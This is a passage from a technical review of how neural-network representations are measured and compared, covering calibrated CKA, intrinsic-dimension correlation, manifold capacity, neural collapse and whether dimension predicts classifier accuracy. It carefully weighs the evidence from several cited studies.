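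A separate bias arises when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be larger even if the networks are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both biases by calibrating the score against shuffled data:

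1. Compute the score s for the real pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same order for all its layers, and recompute the score. If s is a maximum over pairs of layers, take the maximum again. Repeat this, for example 200 times.
3. Find the value τ that marks the top 5 per cent of all these scores, including the real one.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

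On artificial data with no relationship, the raw scores grew with the number of units and layers, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. The method closely matched the 2024 paper's correction for CKA. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum did not remove the effect of depth.

Gröger and colleagues used the method to reassess the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger's team gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and compared 204 pairs of models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards.

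The trend persisted for a different score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other. With k = 10, the score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The overlap expected by chance is k/(P − 1), or about 1 per cent here, regardless of layer width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

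Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of this conclusion. The chance level of CKA is highest for the layers with the highest participation ratios, which need not be the layers that match best. Suppose that two small models have a maximum CKA of 0.5 and a chance threshold of 0.2, while two larger models have 0.6 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so calibration reverses the order. In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign.

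Neighbour overlap and CKA measure different things. A transformation that changes distances but keeps their order leaves every neighbour the same, yet it can lower CKA, in extreme cases almost to zero. A trend in CKA can therefore disappear even when networks agree strongly, across the whole data set, about which inputs are closer together. Neighbour overlap also depends on scale, because with k fixed, a larger sample compares the networks over shorter distances. The calibration work gives good reason to distrust comparisons of raw CKA between networks of different sizes, but it does not show whether global similarity grows with ability. Debiased CKA would be a useful further test, since its chance level is zero for every pair of layers.

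### Correlation based on intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension gives another way to detect dependence between layers. In the circle examples, the layers (cos t, sin t) and (cos 2t, sin 2t) each have intrinsic dimension 1. If they were independent, joining their activation vectors into one list of four numbers would give a cloud of dimension 2. But t determines all four numbers, so the joint dimension is only 1.

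Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, turned this idea into a score:

IdCor(X, Y) = (d_X + d_Y − d_XY) / max(d_X, d_Y).

Here d_X and d_Y are the intrinsic dimensions of the two sets of activations, after scaling every unit to variance 1, and d_XY is the dimension of the joined set. The formula is modeled on a normalized form of mutual information, with dimension in place of entropy. For the two circles it gives (1 + 1 − 1)/1 = 1, where CCA and linear CKA give 0. The test for whether a dependence is real shuffles one set 100 times and counts how often the shuffled data have a lower joint dimension than the real data.

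They estimated the dimensions with TwoNN and first tried the score on sets of 5,000 artificial points. In the harder tests, each set had four variables, and some or all of the second set's variables were sines and cosines of the first set's. Distance correlation, a nonlinear score computed from the distances between points, served as a comparison:

| Test | True dependence | Distance correlation | IdCor |
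|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables on a straight line | complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two variables on a spiral | complete | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Two independent variables | none | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Four variables, all determined | complete | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Four variables, two determined | half | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Four variables, none determined | none | 0.00 | 0.01 |

IdCor detected every dependence, but its scores for the partly and fully determined sets of four variables differed from the correct values of 0.5 and 1. TwoNN overestimated the joint dimensions, giving 6.4 and 4.9 instead of 6 and 4. The original variables ranged over several periods of the sine waves, so the joined set probably curved too tightly for TwoNN to estimate its dimension accurately from 5,000 points. When the variables covered only one period, the score for complete dependence rose to 0.92, but the score for independent sets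 also rose, to 0.15. On the original data, replacing TwoNN with the MLE and 100 neighbours gave scores of 0.38 for complete dependence and 0.17 for none.

TwoNN's bias in high dimensions causes a more serious error for real networks. TwoNN usually underestimates the joined set's dimension most, because that dimension is higher than either part's unless one part determines the other. Suppose TwoNN gives 17 for each of two independent 20-dimensional sets but only 29 for the joined set, whose true dimension is 40. IdCor is then (17 + 17 − 29)/17, or 0.29, although the sets are unrelated. Basile and colleagues found similar values when they compared the ImageNet activations of nine image models with fully shuffled copies. The average score was 0.17, and ResNet-18 scored 0.39. The shuffling test correctly found no significant dependence in these cases, so it is more reliable than the size of the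 score.

They also shuffled images only within each category, comparing each activation vector with one for a different image of the same kind of object. IdCor averaged 0.62, against 0.31 to 0.47 for the other scores. Basile and colleagues suggest from this that classifying the images needs 50 to 75 per cent of the features. That interpretation is doubtful because fully shuffled data can score 0.39.

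For different models given the same images, IdCor averaged 0.87, compared with 0.50 for distance correlation and 0.43 for linear CKA. IdCor's higher value does not mean that it measures similarity better, because both networks compute functions of the same image. If each network keeps all the degrees of freedom in its input, the joint dimension of their activations equals the dimension of each network's activations, and IdCor is 1 whatever the networks have learned. Even in an untrained network with 15 layers, IdCor between the input digit images and the final activations stayed above 0.75. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that IdCor is less informative about geometry because it ignores nonlinear changes.

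This objection is weaker when the networks receive different inputs. On news photographs and their captions, IdCor averaged 0.66 across pairs of image and text models, including image-image and text-text pairs, while the other scores averaged 0.25 to 0.29 and showed little relationship between images and text. Another test joined the text activations for five captions of each photograph, then shuffled the captions one set at a time. IdCor fell almost linearly as more sets were shuffled, and the dependence remained significant until all five were shuffled. A caption does not determine its photograph, so the dependence must come from content that both models represent.

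## The geometry of classes and how easily a linear readout separates them

Researchers can compute a dimension, a spectrum or a CKA score without knowing what task a network performs. Suppose a layer represents cats and dogs as two round clouds in the same 20 dimensions. Moving the clouds apart doesn't change the dimension of either, but it can turn a very hard classification problem into an easy one. Manifold capacity, a measure from statistical physics, treats all of a layer's activations for one class as a single object, the class manifold, and measures how many of these objects per unit a linear classifier can separate. A class manifold can be any cloud of points, and need not be a manifold in the strict mathematical sense.

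### Two points per unit

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations and assigns one of two labels according to its sign. Geometrically, it cuts the space with a flat surface through the origin. Cover showed in 1965 how many labellings of P points such a cut can produce in a layer of N units:

2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. (The points must be in general position, which means that any N of them are linearly independent.) Four points in a layer of two units have 16 possible labellings, and a cut can produce 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of them. The share is exactly half whenever P = 2N, and in large layers it changes abruptly around that value. With 1,000 units, a classifier can nearly always separate 1,800 randomly labelled points, and almost never 2,200. The capacity of single points is therefore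 2 per unit.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, replaced the points with manifolds. At the opposite extreme from a point is a flat sheet that extends forever in D directions. A classifier can give the whole sheet one label only if its weights are perpendicular to all D directions. P sheets use up PD of the N dimensions and leave N − PD in which to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). The capacity α of a manifold of finite size lies between the two extremes:

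2/(1 + 2D) ≤ α ≤ 2.

For D = 20 the limits are 0.049 and 2, so the dimension alone leaves a fortyfold range.

### Manifold radius and manifold dimension

To narrow that range, Chung and colleagues worked out which part of a manifold matters to the classifier. The weights of the cut with the widest margin are a combination of one point from each manifold that the margin touches. They call this the anchor point. Its position depends on where the other manifolds lie and how they are labelled, so they average over random arrangements, which a random Gaussian vector t represents. If s is the anchor point's displacement from the class centre, measured in units of the centre's distance from the origin, then

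R² = average of |s|²

D = average of (t·s/|s|)².

R is the manifold radius and D the manifold dimension. For D above about 5, these two numbers are enough to give the capacity. With κ² = R²D/(1 + R²),

1/α ≈ (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ),

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ(κ) is the probability that it falls below κ. A radius of zero gives α = 2, as for points. When κ is large, the formula simplifies to α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

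| Capacity | D = 5 | D = 20 | D = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| R = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| R = 1 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 0.024 |

A low dimension alone does not make classes easy to separate. Classes with a dimension of 80 and a radius of 0.1 are slightly easier to separate than classes with a dimension of 5 and a radius of 0.5.

Manifold dimension also differs from linear and intrinsic dimension. Chung and colleagues applied the theory to rings like the winding curve with 50 frequencies, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 100. If such a ring is small compared with its distance from the origin, its manifold dimension is about 2 ln 100, or 9. This dimension approaches 100 as the ring grows.

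Ellipsoids behave similarly. For a small ellipsoid, the manifold dimension equals the participation ratio. An ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long has a manifold dimension of about 14 when small, but this rises towards 200 as the ellipsoid grows, because a classifier can ignore the short axes of a small ellipsoid but must cut parallel to every axis of a very large one. Chung and colleagues also built an ellipsoid from the spectrum of one ImageNet class in the last layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet. It extended in 1,023 directions, yet its manifold dimension was about 15 when they made it small.

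### What the theory assumes

The formulas assume that the centres and axes of different manifolds point in random, unrelated directions, and that each manifold gets one of two labels at random with equal probability. They also assume that there are many manifolds and many units, while each manifold's dimension stays fixed.

Coin-toss labels make about half of the manifolds positive, whereas a typical classification task, such as picking out one category from a thousand, makes only a fraction f = 0.001 positive. For single points, rare positive labels raise the capacity roughly as 1/(f |ln f|). Chung and colleagues found that manifolds show the same increase only if fR² is much smaller than 1. Capacity for coin-toss labels therefore describes how well a linear readout could separate arbitrary groupings of a layer's classes, which can differ from how well it separates the grouping the network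 learned.

Unrelated directions are an even less realistic assumption, because cats and dogs share features that cats and lorries do not. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that every pair of class centres has a cosine similarity of ρ because all the centres share one component. That component does not help tell the classes apart, so only the rest of each centre, of length √(1 − ρ), is useful, and the effective radius becomes R/√(1 − ρ). For R = 0.5 and D = 20, a similarity of 0.9 raises the effective radius to 1.58 and lowers the capacity from 0.20 to 0.065. ReLU layers are likely to have such a component, because their activations are never negative. Centring the layer removes it, but not the components that only some of the classes share.

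Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022), extended the theory to correlated manifolds. A later version called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) adds measures of how closely the centres of different classes align and how closely their axes align. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) repeats a test of GLUE on pairs of artificial Gaussian clouds in 1,000 dimensions, changing one property at a time. Each measure changed with the property it was meant to estimate, and greater alignment of either the centres or the axes lowered the capacity.

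### Capacity in trained networks

Researchers can also measure capacity directly, without a formula:

1. Project the activations for all P classes onto n random directions.
2. Give each class a random label and check whether a linear classifier can separate the two groups.
3. Repeat with new directions and labels to find the success rate.
4. Find the smallest n for which the rate is at least one half. The capacity is P/n.

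If 100 classes in a layer of 512 units remain separable half the time in 250 dimensions, the capacity is 0.4. Measuring capacity this way is slow, so most studies use the theory instead. Two layers on which a linear probe scores 100 per cent can still differ in how many dimensions they need to keep the classes separable, and capacity measures that difference. As *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* explains, capacity does not measure how well the best decoder does with access to every neuron.

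In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to deep image classifiers, interpreting capacity as the amount of linearly decodable information about an object's identity per unit. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this line of work as showing that class manifolds in vision models become progressively easier to separate across layers. In the same kind of network, estimates of intrinsic dimension rise and then fall, so a rising dimension in the early layers need not make the classes harder to separate.

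*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses capacity to study training. A network can improve its accuracy while its hidden layers hardly change (lazy learning), or it can build new features (rich learning). Chou and colleagues controlled the balance by changing how fast the hidden layers learned relative to the final readout. In two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, richer training produced a higher capacity. Their proof, which covers only the first training step of a simplified two-layer network, shows that capacity rises with the size of the step and that accuracy rises with capacity.

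Their results also show why capacity needs to be broken down into its parts. They trained recurrent networks on standard neuroscience tasks from two kinds of starting weights. The two groups of networks reached about the same capacity, but one ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension. Under the formula, for example, classes with R = 1 and D = 20 have the same capacity, 0.091, as classes with R = 2 and D = 12.5. Someone who measured only dimension would wrongly conclude that the second set was easier to separate.

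Chou and colleagues found that accuracy soon levelled off in the classifier VGG-11, but the geometry of its classes kept changing. They describe four learning stages, in which the classes first became more compact, then more aligned with one another, then less aligned, and finally their centres moved further out of alignment. They saw this sequence in one network on one data set, so it may not be general.

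### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a classifier has labelled every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the last hidden layer during this period. They trained networks from three families of design on seven sets of images and found four changes, which they named neural collapse:

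- The activations for each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. For K classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(K − 1), the widest separation possible if all the angles are equal.
- The weight vector that the final classifier uses for each class becomes proportional to that class's mean.
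- The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Under the second property, the means lie at the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees. Papyan and colleagues also proved that, for two standard kinds of classifier trained on fixed activations, the first two properties imply the other two.

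To measure the shrinking, they compared the covariance within classes with the covariance of the class means. On the training images, the ratio of the first to the second kept falling well after the training error had reached zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed this but found that new images did not collapse in the same way in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

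Papyan and colleagues also argue that collapse improves accuracy on new images. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and data set. It fell in the other three, two of which used ImageNet, the largest data set. The median gain over all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. However, for each combination they had chosen the learning rate with the best test result at the last epoch, which favours runs that improve late. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of collapse from other effects of longer training.

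### Ten classes with dimension 9 and dimension 0

Full collapse is a hard case for the idea that a layer has one dimension. Suppose that ten classes of equal size have collapsed completely. The ten means are the corners of a simplex, which spans nine directions, and the variance λ is the same along each. The participation ratio is

(9λ)²/(9λ²) = 9.

The effective rank, which counts the directions in which the class means differ, is also 9. The intrinsic dimension, which counts the ways an activation can vary within its class, is 0, as it is for any finite set of points.

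Both values are less stable than they look. The participation ratio depends on how many inputs each class has. If one class supplies half the inputs and the other nine share the rest equally, the ratio falls to about 5, even though the ten points have not moved. The intrinsic dimension depends on the collapse being exact, in which case every nearest-neighbour distance is zero and TwoNN's ratio is undefined. In a real network each class keeps a little variation, and neighbour-based estimators are unaffected by its absolute size. If that variation forms a round cloud in 15 dimensions, TwoNN will give an estimate near 15, even if the cloud is a millionth as wide as the gaps between classes.

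A researcher could therefore report a dimension of 0, 9 or 15 for nearly the same activations. None of these numbers measures how easy the task has become. A linear classifier with a bias can split the ten points into any two groups, and in the theory, capacity is highest when each class is a single point.

### When compression stops paying

A class that has collapsed to a point gains nothing from shrinking further. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measure this with a quantity called utility, Ψ, which lies between 0 and 1. It corrects the simplified formula for capacity:

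α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D.

With D fixed at 20, reducing the radius from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the term in brackets by about 50, but the capacity given by the fuller formula by only 11. Reducing the radius again to 0.01 multiplies the term in brackets by about 99 and the capacity by 1.8. Utility falls from about 0.9 to 0.2 and then to 0.004. A low utility therefore means the network has compressed its classes more than separating them requires.

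Such compression can be harmful if the layer is later used for other categories. At full collapse, every image of a dog produces the same vector, so no classifier can distinguish the breeds. Chou and colleagues tested a milder form of this idea on many networks trained on CIFAR-10, all with a test accuracy between 88 and 95 per cent. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activations for images from new categories. Networks whose CIFAR-10 classes had a lower manifold dimension and utility did worse. The participation ratio within classes also strongly predicted performance, so some of the useful information is available without the theory.

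They then tested the two measures on pretrained ImageNet models, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 designs, dimension and utility gave the same prediction of which set would transfer better to other images. Over nine new data sets, that prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent). Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in about a third of them. But eight of the 14 designs belong to one family, RegNet. For the three vision transformers, the geometric prediction was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons, slightly worse than guessing.

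Chou and colleagues also state limits to the finding. On corrupted images of the original categories, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have a very high manifold dimension and generalize badly, so a high value is a good sign only among trained networks of similar accuracy. In the 2025 experiments on CIFAR-100, the richest training damaged transfer in both networks tested. The new classes had a larger radius in VGG-11 and a higher dimension in ResNet-18, so detecting both failures would require measuring both quantities.

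### When there are no classes

The results of all these measures depend on how someone divides the inputs into classes. The same layer can have a high capacity for animals and a low one for breeds. Capacity also measures only linear separability. If one class forms a ring around another, no hyperplane can separate them, but a later layer might do so easily. A low capacity in an early layer is therefore no evidence that the layer lacks the information needed to tell the classes apart.

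Open-ended text generation has no obvious classes. If each possible next token were a class, one activation vector would usually belong to several classes, because most passages have many acceptable continuations. Collapsing each class to a point would also be undesirable, because two passages with the same next word may need different words after it.

Some researchers have adapted the method instead. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) replaces labels with numbers, such as an object's position, and measures how many manifolds per unit a linear readout can map to the right value within a chosen tolerance. This version suits quantities such as the number of characters in a line. As with classes, a higher dimension lowers the capacity in the models the paper solves. *Emergent Manifold Separability* keeps the classes but defines them by concept, and tracks how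 separable the concepts are as a language model reasons through a problem. It describes the use of capacity on large language models as nascent. Both approaches require the researcher to name the variable or concept in advance, so they can only test a guess the researcher already has about what a language model represents.

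## Whether dimension predicts accuracy

Unlike manifold capacity, dimension can be measured without class labels, so researchers hope to use it to judge networks on unlabelled data. Several studies report strong correlations between dimension and accuracy. Some find that accurate networks have a low intrinsic dimension, and others find that they have a high linear dimension. Most of these studies compare networks that also differ in many other ways.

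### Low intrinsic dimension in accurate classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 across 14 image classifiers between the estimated dimension of the last layer and top-5 error, the share of new images whose correct category is not among the network's five highest-ranked predictions. They estimated dimension from about 2,000 training images drawn from all the ImageNet categories, and the estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Among the five ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99.

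The correlation between dimension and accuracy disappeared when the network design stayed fixed. Ansuini's team trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fifty times from different random weights and found a correlation of −0.003. They attribute this to the small differences in accuracy between runs, which is plausible. If errors varied only a tenth as much as they did among the 14 networks, with the same scatter around the line, the expected correlation would be about 0.27 in size, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 50 runs. Even so, dimension would not have helped anyone choose between those 50 networks.

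A control with random labels gave a much clearer difference. When a small network learned handwritten digits with their correct labels, the estimated dimension fell towards the output. A network of the same design trained on shuffled labels fitted them perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Its estimated dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network and nearly reached the maximum of ten in the ten-unit output layer. This is probably because the network had to separate similar digits to give them different labels. The two networks also had different training schedules, which may account for some of the gap. The control suggests that dimension can be used to detect a network that has memorized random labels, but this is far easier than ranking two good classifiers.

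### Regularization and delayed generalization

Comparing networks of one design trained with different settings removes many of the differences between families. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) varied regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with various strengths of weight decay and of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Every network classified its training images perfectly.

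Stronger regularization lowered the intrinsic dimension of the last layer, and networks with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate on new images. But with too much regularization, accuracy fell while the dimension kept falling, so picking the network with the lowest dimension would give one of the least accurate.

Brown and colleagues found that dimension was highest after the first block of layers, and that excessive regularization also lowered this peak. They suggest that the early layers were then extracting too few features. The ratio of the peak to the last layer's dimension correlated with accuracy in both data sets. This is a sensible hypothesis, but it needs testing on other network designs. Regularization also changes a network's weights and margins, so the experiment does not show that the change in dimension improves accuracy.

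They also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but much later suddenly begins to succeed on new examples. They trained 16 small transformers on division modulo 97, varying the weight decay and the amount of training data. When a network grokked, its last-layer dimension dropped at about the same time. Each network's lowest last-layer dimension averaged 8.53 among those that grokked and 16.16 among those that had not generalized after 40,000 steps.

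The timing is better evidence than the two averages, because the groups also differed in weight decay and training data. In some runs with little data, the dimension briefly rose before it fell. The drop happened as accuracy improved, so it was no clear early sign of the improvement. A new internal method for division could have caused both changes.

### A bound with dimension in the exponent

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a link. The central idea takes three steps:

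1. Suppose that a network gives the correct output for all N training inputs. A new input's activation vector lies at some distance r from the nearest training vector.
2. Suppose also that moving a distance r through the activation space changes neither the network's output nor the correct output by more than Kr. The error on the new input is then at most 2Kr.
3. If the vectors lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance r shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) as the training set grows.

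The average loss is therefore at most of order N^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes 2^d times as much data, or about 4,000 times for d = 12 and 34 million times for d = 25.

The bound does not imply that the network with the lower dimension is more accurate. It is only an upper limit, and its constant can differ between networks. Suppose one network has d = 12 and a constant of 10, and another has d = 25 and a constant of 1. The first has the higher bound until the training set reaches about 10^23 examples. The argument also assumes perfect training accuracy and a correct output that changes smoothly, so it does not cover noisy labels.

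Konz and Mazurowski tested the relationship with six image classifiers on two-class tasks from 11 data sets, using 500 to 1,750 training images. Test loss usually rose with the last layer's intrinsic dimension. However, their plots combine data sets, and a harder task could raise both the dimension and the loss.

The tests also showed that the constant can matter a lot. With similar input dimensions and training sets of the same size, the classifiers did much worse on medical scans than on ordinary pictures. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that this is because very similar scans can have different labels, for example when one contains a small tumour. Their measure of this "label sharpness" was about 2.5 times higher for the scans, though they say other factors may contribute.

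Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, derive a bound that includes two further influences. The first is how sensitive the network's predictions and the best possible predictions are to small changes in a layer's activations. The second is how much information about the label the layer has lost. A layer that gives the same vector for every input has dimension zero, but it has lost all information about the label, and more data cannot restore it. The bound depends on the sensitivity of the best possible predictor even at the output layer, where no later part of the network can amplify errors.

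Yu and colleagues also measure dimension on inputs the network did not train on. Training adjusts the weights to fit the training inputs, so the activations for those inputs are not independent samples. Ansuini's team used training images for their main correlation, which makes that result harder to connect to this theory.

### Self-supervised networks

Predicting accuracy without labels would be especially useful for self-supervised networks, which learn without labels but are usually tested with a linear probe that needs them. Mordacq and colleagues propose instead using the spanning-tree estimate of intrinsic dimension, computed from up to 50,000 inputs, as a score they call IdEst. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, computing IdEst took about 2 minutes, compared with 65 for a linear probe.

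The tests covered 33 pretrained vision models, including some trained on images with captions. On four image data sets, models with lower dimension tended to have higher probe accuracy, with Spearman correlations of around −0.8 and Kendall correlations of around −0.6. Spearman's measure is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. Kendall's compares the models two at a time, and −0.6 means that the model with the lower dimension was more accurate in 80 per cent of pairs. Dimension measured on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other data sets. The models trained with captions deviated most visibly from the trend.

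For ImageNet alone, IdEst's correlations were −0.74 and −0.55. On the same models, the correlations for RankMe, the effective-rank score of Garrido and colleagues, were 0.49 and 0.39. The signs are opposite because a high linear dimension counts as good under RankMe. IdEst put about 78 per cent of pairs of models in the right order, and RankMe about 70 per cent.

A harder and more practical task is choosing among versions of one network trained with different settings. Mordacq's team produced about 15 versions for each of several training methods. VICReg and DINO train a network to give similar vectors for altered copies of an image, and I-JEPA trains it to predict the vectors of hidden parts of an image. The table shows the ImageNet probe accuracy of the version that each score selected from the full pool:

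| | VICReg, ResNet-50 | DINO, small transformer | DINO, ResNet-50 | I-JEPA, medium transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best available | 37.5–69.1% | 48.4–69.1% | 57.9–68.4% | 49.0–66.5% |
| IdEst | 65.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| RankMe | 69.1% | 63.6% | 67.3% | 61.9% |
| LiDAR | 65.0% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 63.4% |
| α-ReQ | 53.5% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 49.0% |

LiDAR compares variation between images with variation between altered copies of the same image, so using it requires knowing how the training altered them. α-ReQ uses the decay of the spectrum. On average, the versions selected by IdEst fell short of the best by 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for RankMe, 3.0 for LiDAR and 12.3 for α-ReQ. Four pools are too few to distinguish the first three methods reliably.

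IdEst also had clear failures. When only VICReg's learning rate varied, the versions' accuracy ranged from 62.2 to 66.5 per cent. IdEst selected one with 62.3 per cent, while RankMe selected the best. Which score does better also depends on the test data. On ImageNet, RankMe's choice from the full VICReg pool was more accurate than IdEst's, but averaged over five other image data sets, IdEst's choice reached 65.0 per cent and RankMe's 62.9.

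During training, IdEst fell as probe accuracy rose, except in the first ten or so epochs of a vision transformer. This is weak evidence of a specific link between the two, because any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy.

### High linear dimension in accurate classifiers

Yadav found a positive correlation between accuracy and linear dimension, measured as the participation ratio of the final hidden representation, in 52 classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.64 when Yadav computed the ratio from CIFAR-10 images and 0.50 when he used ImageNet images. Controlling for the number of parameters raised the correlations to 0.75 and 0.67.

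The sign of the correlation reversed for language models fine-tuned to classify text. Among eight models that judged whether sentences were positive or negative, the correlation between participation ratio and accuracy was −0.96. The most accurate model had a ratio of 1.27 and the least accurate had a ratio of 4.43. Among four models on a three-class task, the correlation was −0.94 and the most accurate model had a ratio of 1.89.

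The number of classes could explain the reversal. Under full neural collapse, K equally common classes give a participation ratio of K − 1, which is 1 for two classes and 999 for ImageNet. The ratio may therefore fall toward 1 in a network that learns a two-class task well, but rise toward a much higher value in an ImageNet classifier. If so, neither a high nor a low ratio is good in itself, and comparisons make sense only between networks trained on the same number of classes.

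Yadav also studied "total compression", which divides the last layer's participation ratio by the first layer's and takes the logarithm. More accurate image classifiers had more negative values, meaning greater compression, even though their last-layer ratios were higher. Their first-layer ratios must therefore have been higher by an even larger factor. Much of the correlation between accuracy and compression may come from the first layer, whose design differs between model families.

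For 15 text-generating models, Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality". But quality here is measured by the last layer's participation ratio, so the result is not evidence about accuracy. That ratio is also part of the formula for compression. If the logarithms of the two ratios in the formula varied independently and by equal amounts, their difference would correlate with the last layer's logarithm at 0.71.

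### How both patterns can occur together

Activations can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high linear dimension at the same time, just as a helix is a one-dimensional curve that spans three dimensions. When Mordacq and colleagues trained a network with DINO, the intrinsic dimension estimated by IdEst fell while the linear dimension measured by RankMe rose. They suggest that the activations spread over more directions while staying on a curved, low-dimensional manifold.

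Separate clusters can also combine a high participation ratio with a low intrinsic dimension, without curvature. Suppose images from 1,000 classes begin as one round cloud in 50 dimensions, so the participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension are both 50. Training then moves the class centres apart in 999 directions and shrinks each class to a small round cloud in 15 dimensions, and both changes help a linear classifier. The participation ratio rises to nearly 999, while the intrinsic dimension within each class falls to 15.

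IdEst may respond to the separation directly, because it depends on how quickly a spanning tree lengthens as points are added. In 20 dimensions, four times as many points make the tree 3.73 times as long. If links between clusters make up a tenth of the original length and stay the same, the tree becomes only 3.46 times as long, and the estimate drops to about 9.5 even though no cluster has lost any dimensions. It is unknown whether this happened in the 33 models, but it would help explain why IdEst predicts how well a linear probe can separate classes.

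### Related networks, depth and size

Networks from one family share most of their design, so treating them as independent makes a correlation look more certain than it is. Yadav's 52 models come from 13 families. If all 52 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ImageNet partial correlation of 0.67 would be about 0.48 to 0.80. With 13 independent models, it would be about 0.15 to 0.90. The right interval is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second, because models in the same family still differ.

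Related networks also tend to become more accurate as they grow, so size or depth could predict accuracy as well as dimension does. In the five ResNets that Ansuini's team tested, error falls with every increase in depth from 18 layers to 152, so depth alone ranks them perfectly by accuracy. Among Yadav's models, depth had a correlation of 0.64 with ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the participation ratio. Adjusting for parameter count changed the correlations to 0.61 for depth and 0.67 for the ratio. With 52 related models, that difference is too small to show that the ratio is the better predictor.

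IdEst can also be compared with model size as a predictor of accuracy. Mordacq and colleagues list the design and ImageNet accuracy of 31 models, which fall into four rough size classes: ResNet-50s and small transformers, medium transformers, large transformers, and anything larger. When two models come from different classes, the bigger one is more accurate in 310 of 354 pairs (88 per cent). If half of the same-class pairs are counted as correct, size ranks about 79 per cent of all pairs correctly, compared with about 78 per cent for IdEst. Dimension may still improve predictions based on size, but the correlations alone do not show that it does.

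A size baseline cannot distinguish between versions of the same network, so IdEst's successes there are more informative. How informative they are still depends on how much the versions differ in accuracy. Choosing between versions with 49 and 66 per cent accuracy is much easier than choosing between two at 65 and 66. Mordacq's team also notes that ranking is harder when accuracies are close together.

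### Width and choice of layer

Layer width affects linear dimension directly, because neither the effective rank nor the participation ratio can exceed the number of units. Garrido and colleagues, who introduced RankMe, advised against using it to compare different designs. In the IdEst study, the largest DINOv3 model was an obvious outlier on RankMe, although it was only about a point more accurate than a smaller version with a much narrower output.

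Intrinsic dimension does not depend directly on width in this way. The last hidden layers that Ansuini and colleagues compared had between 512 and 4,096 units, but ResNet-152, with 2,048, had the lowest estimate, so width alone does not explain their result. The layers also differ in function, since the last hidden layer in a ResNet averages features over image positions, whereas in AlexNet and VGG it is fully connected. Self-supervised models are similarly hard to compare, because some provide a special token for classification and others need an average over all patches.

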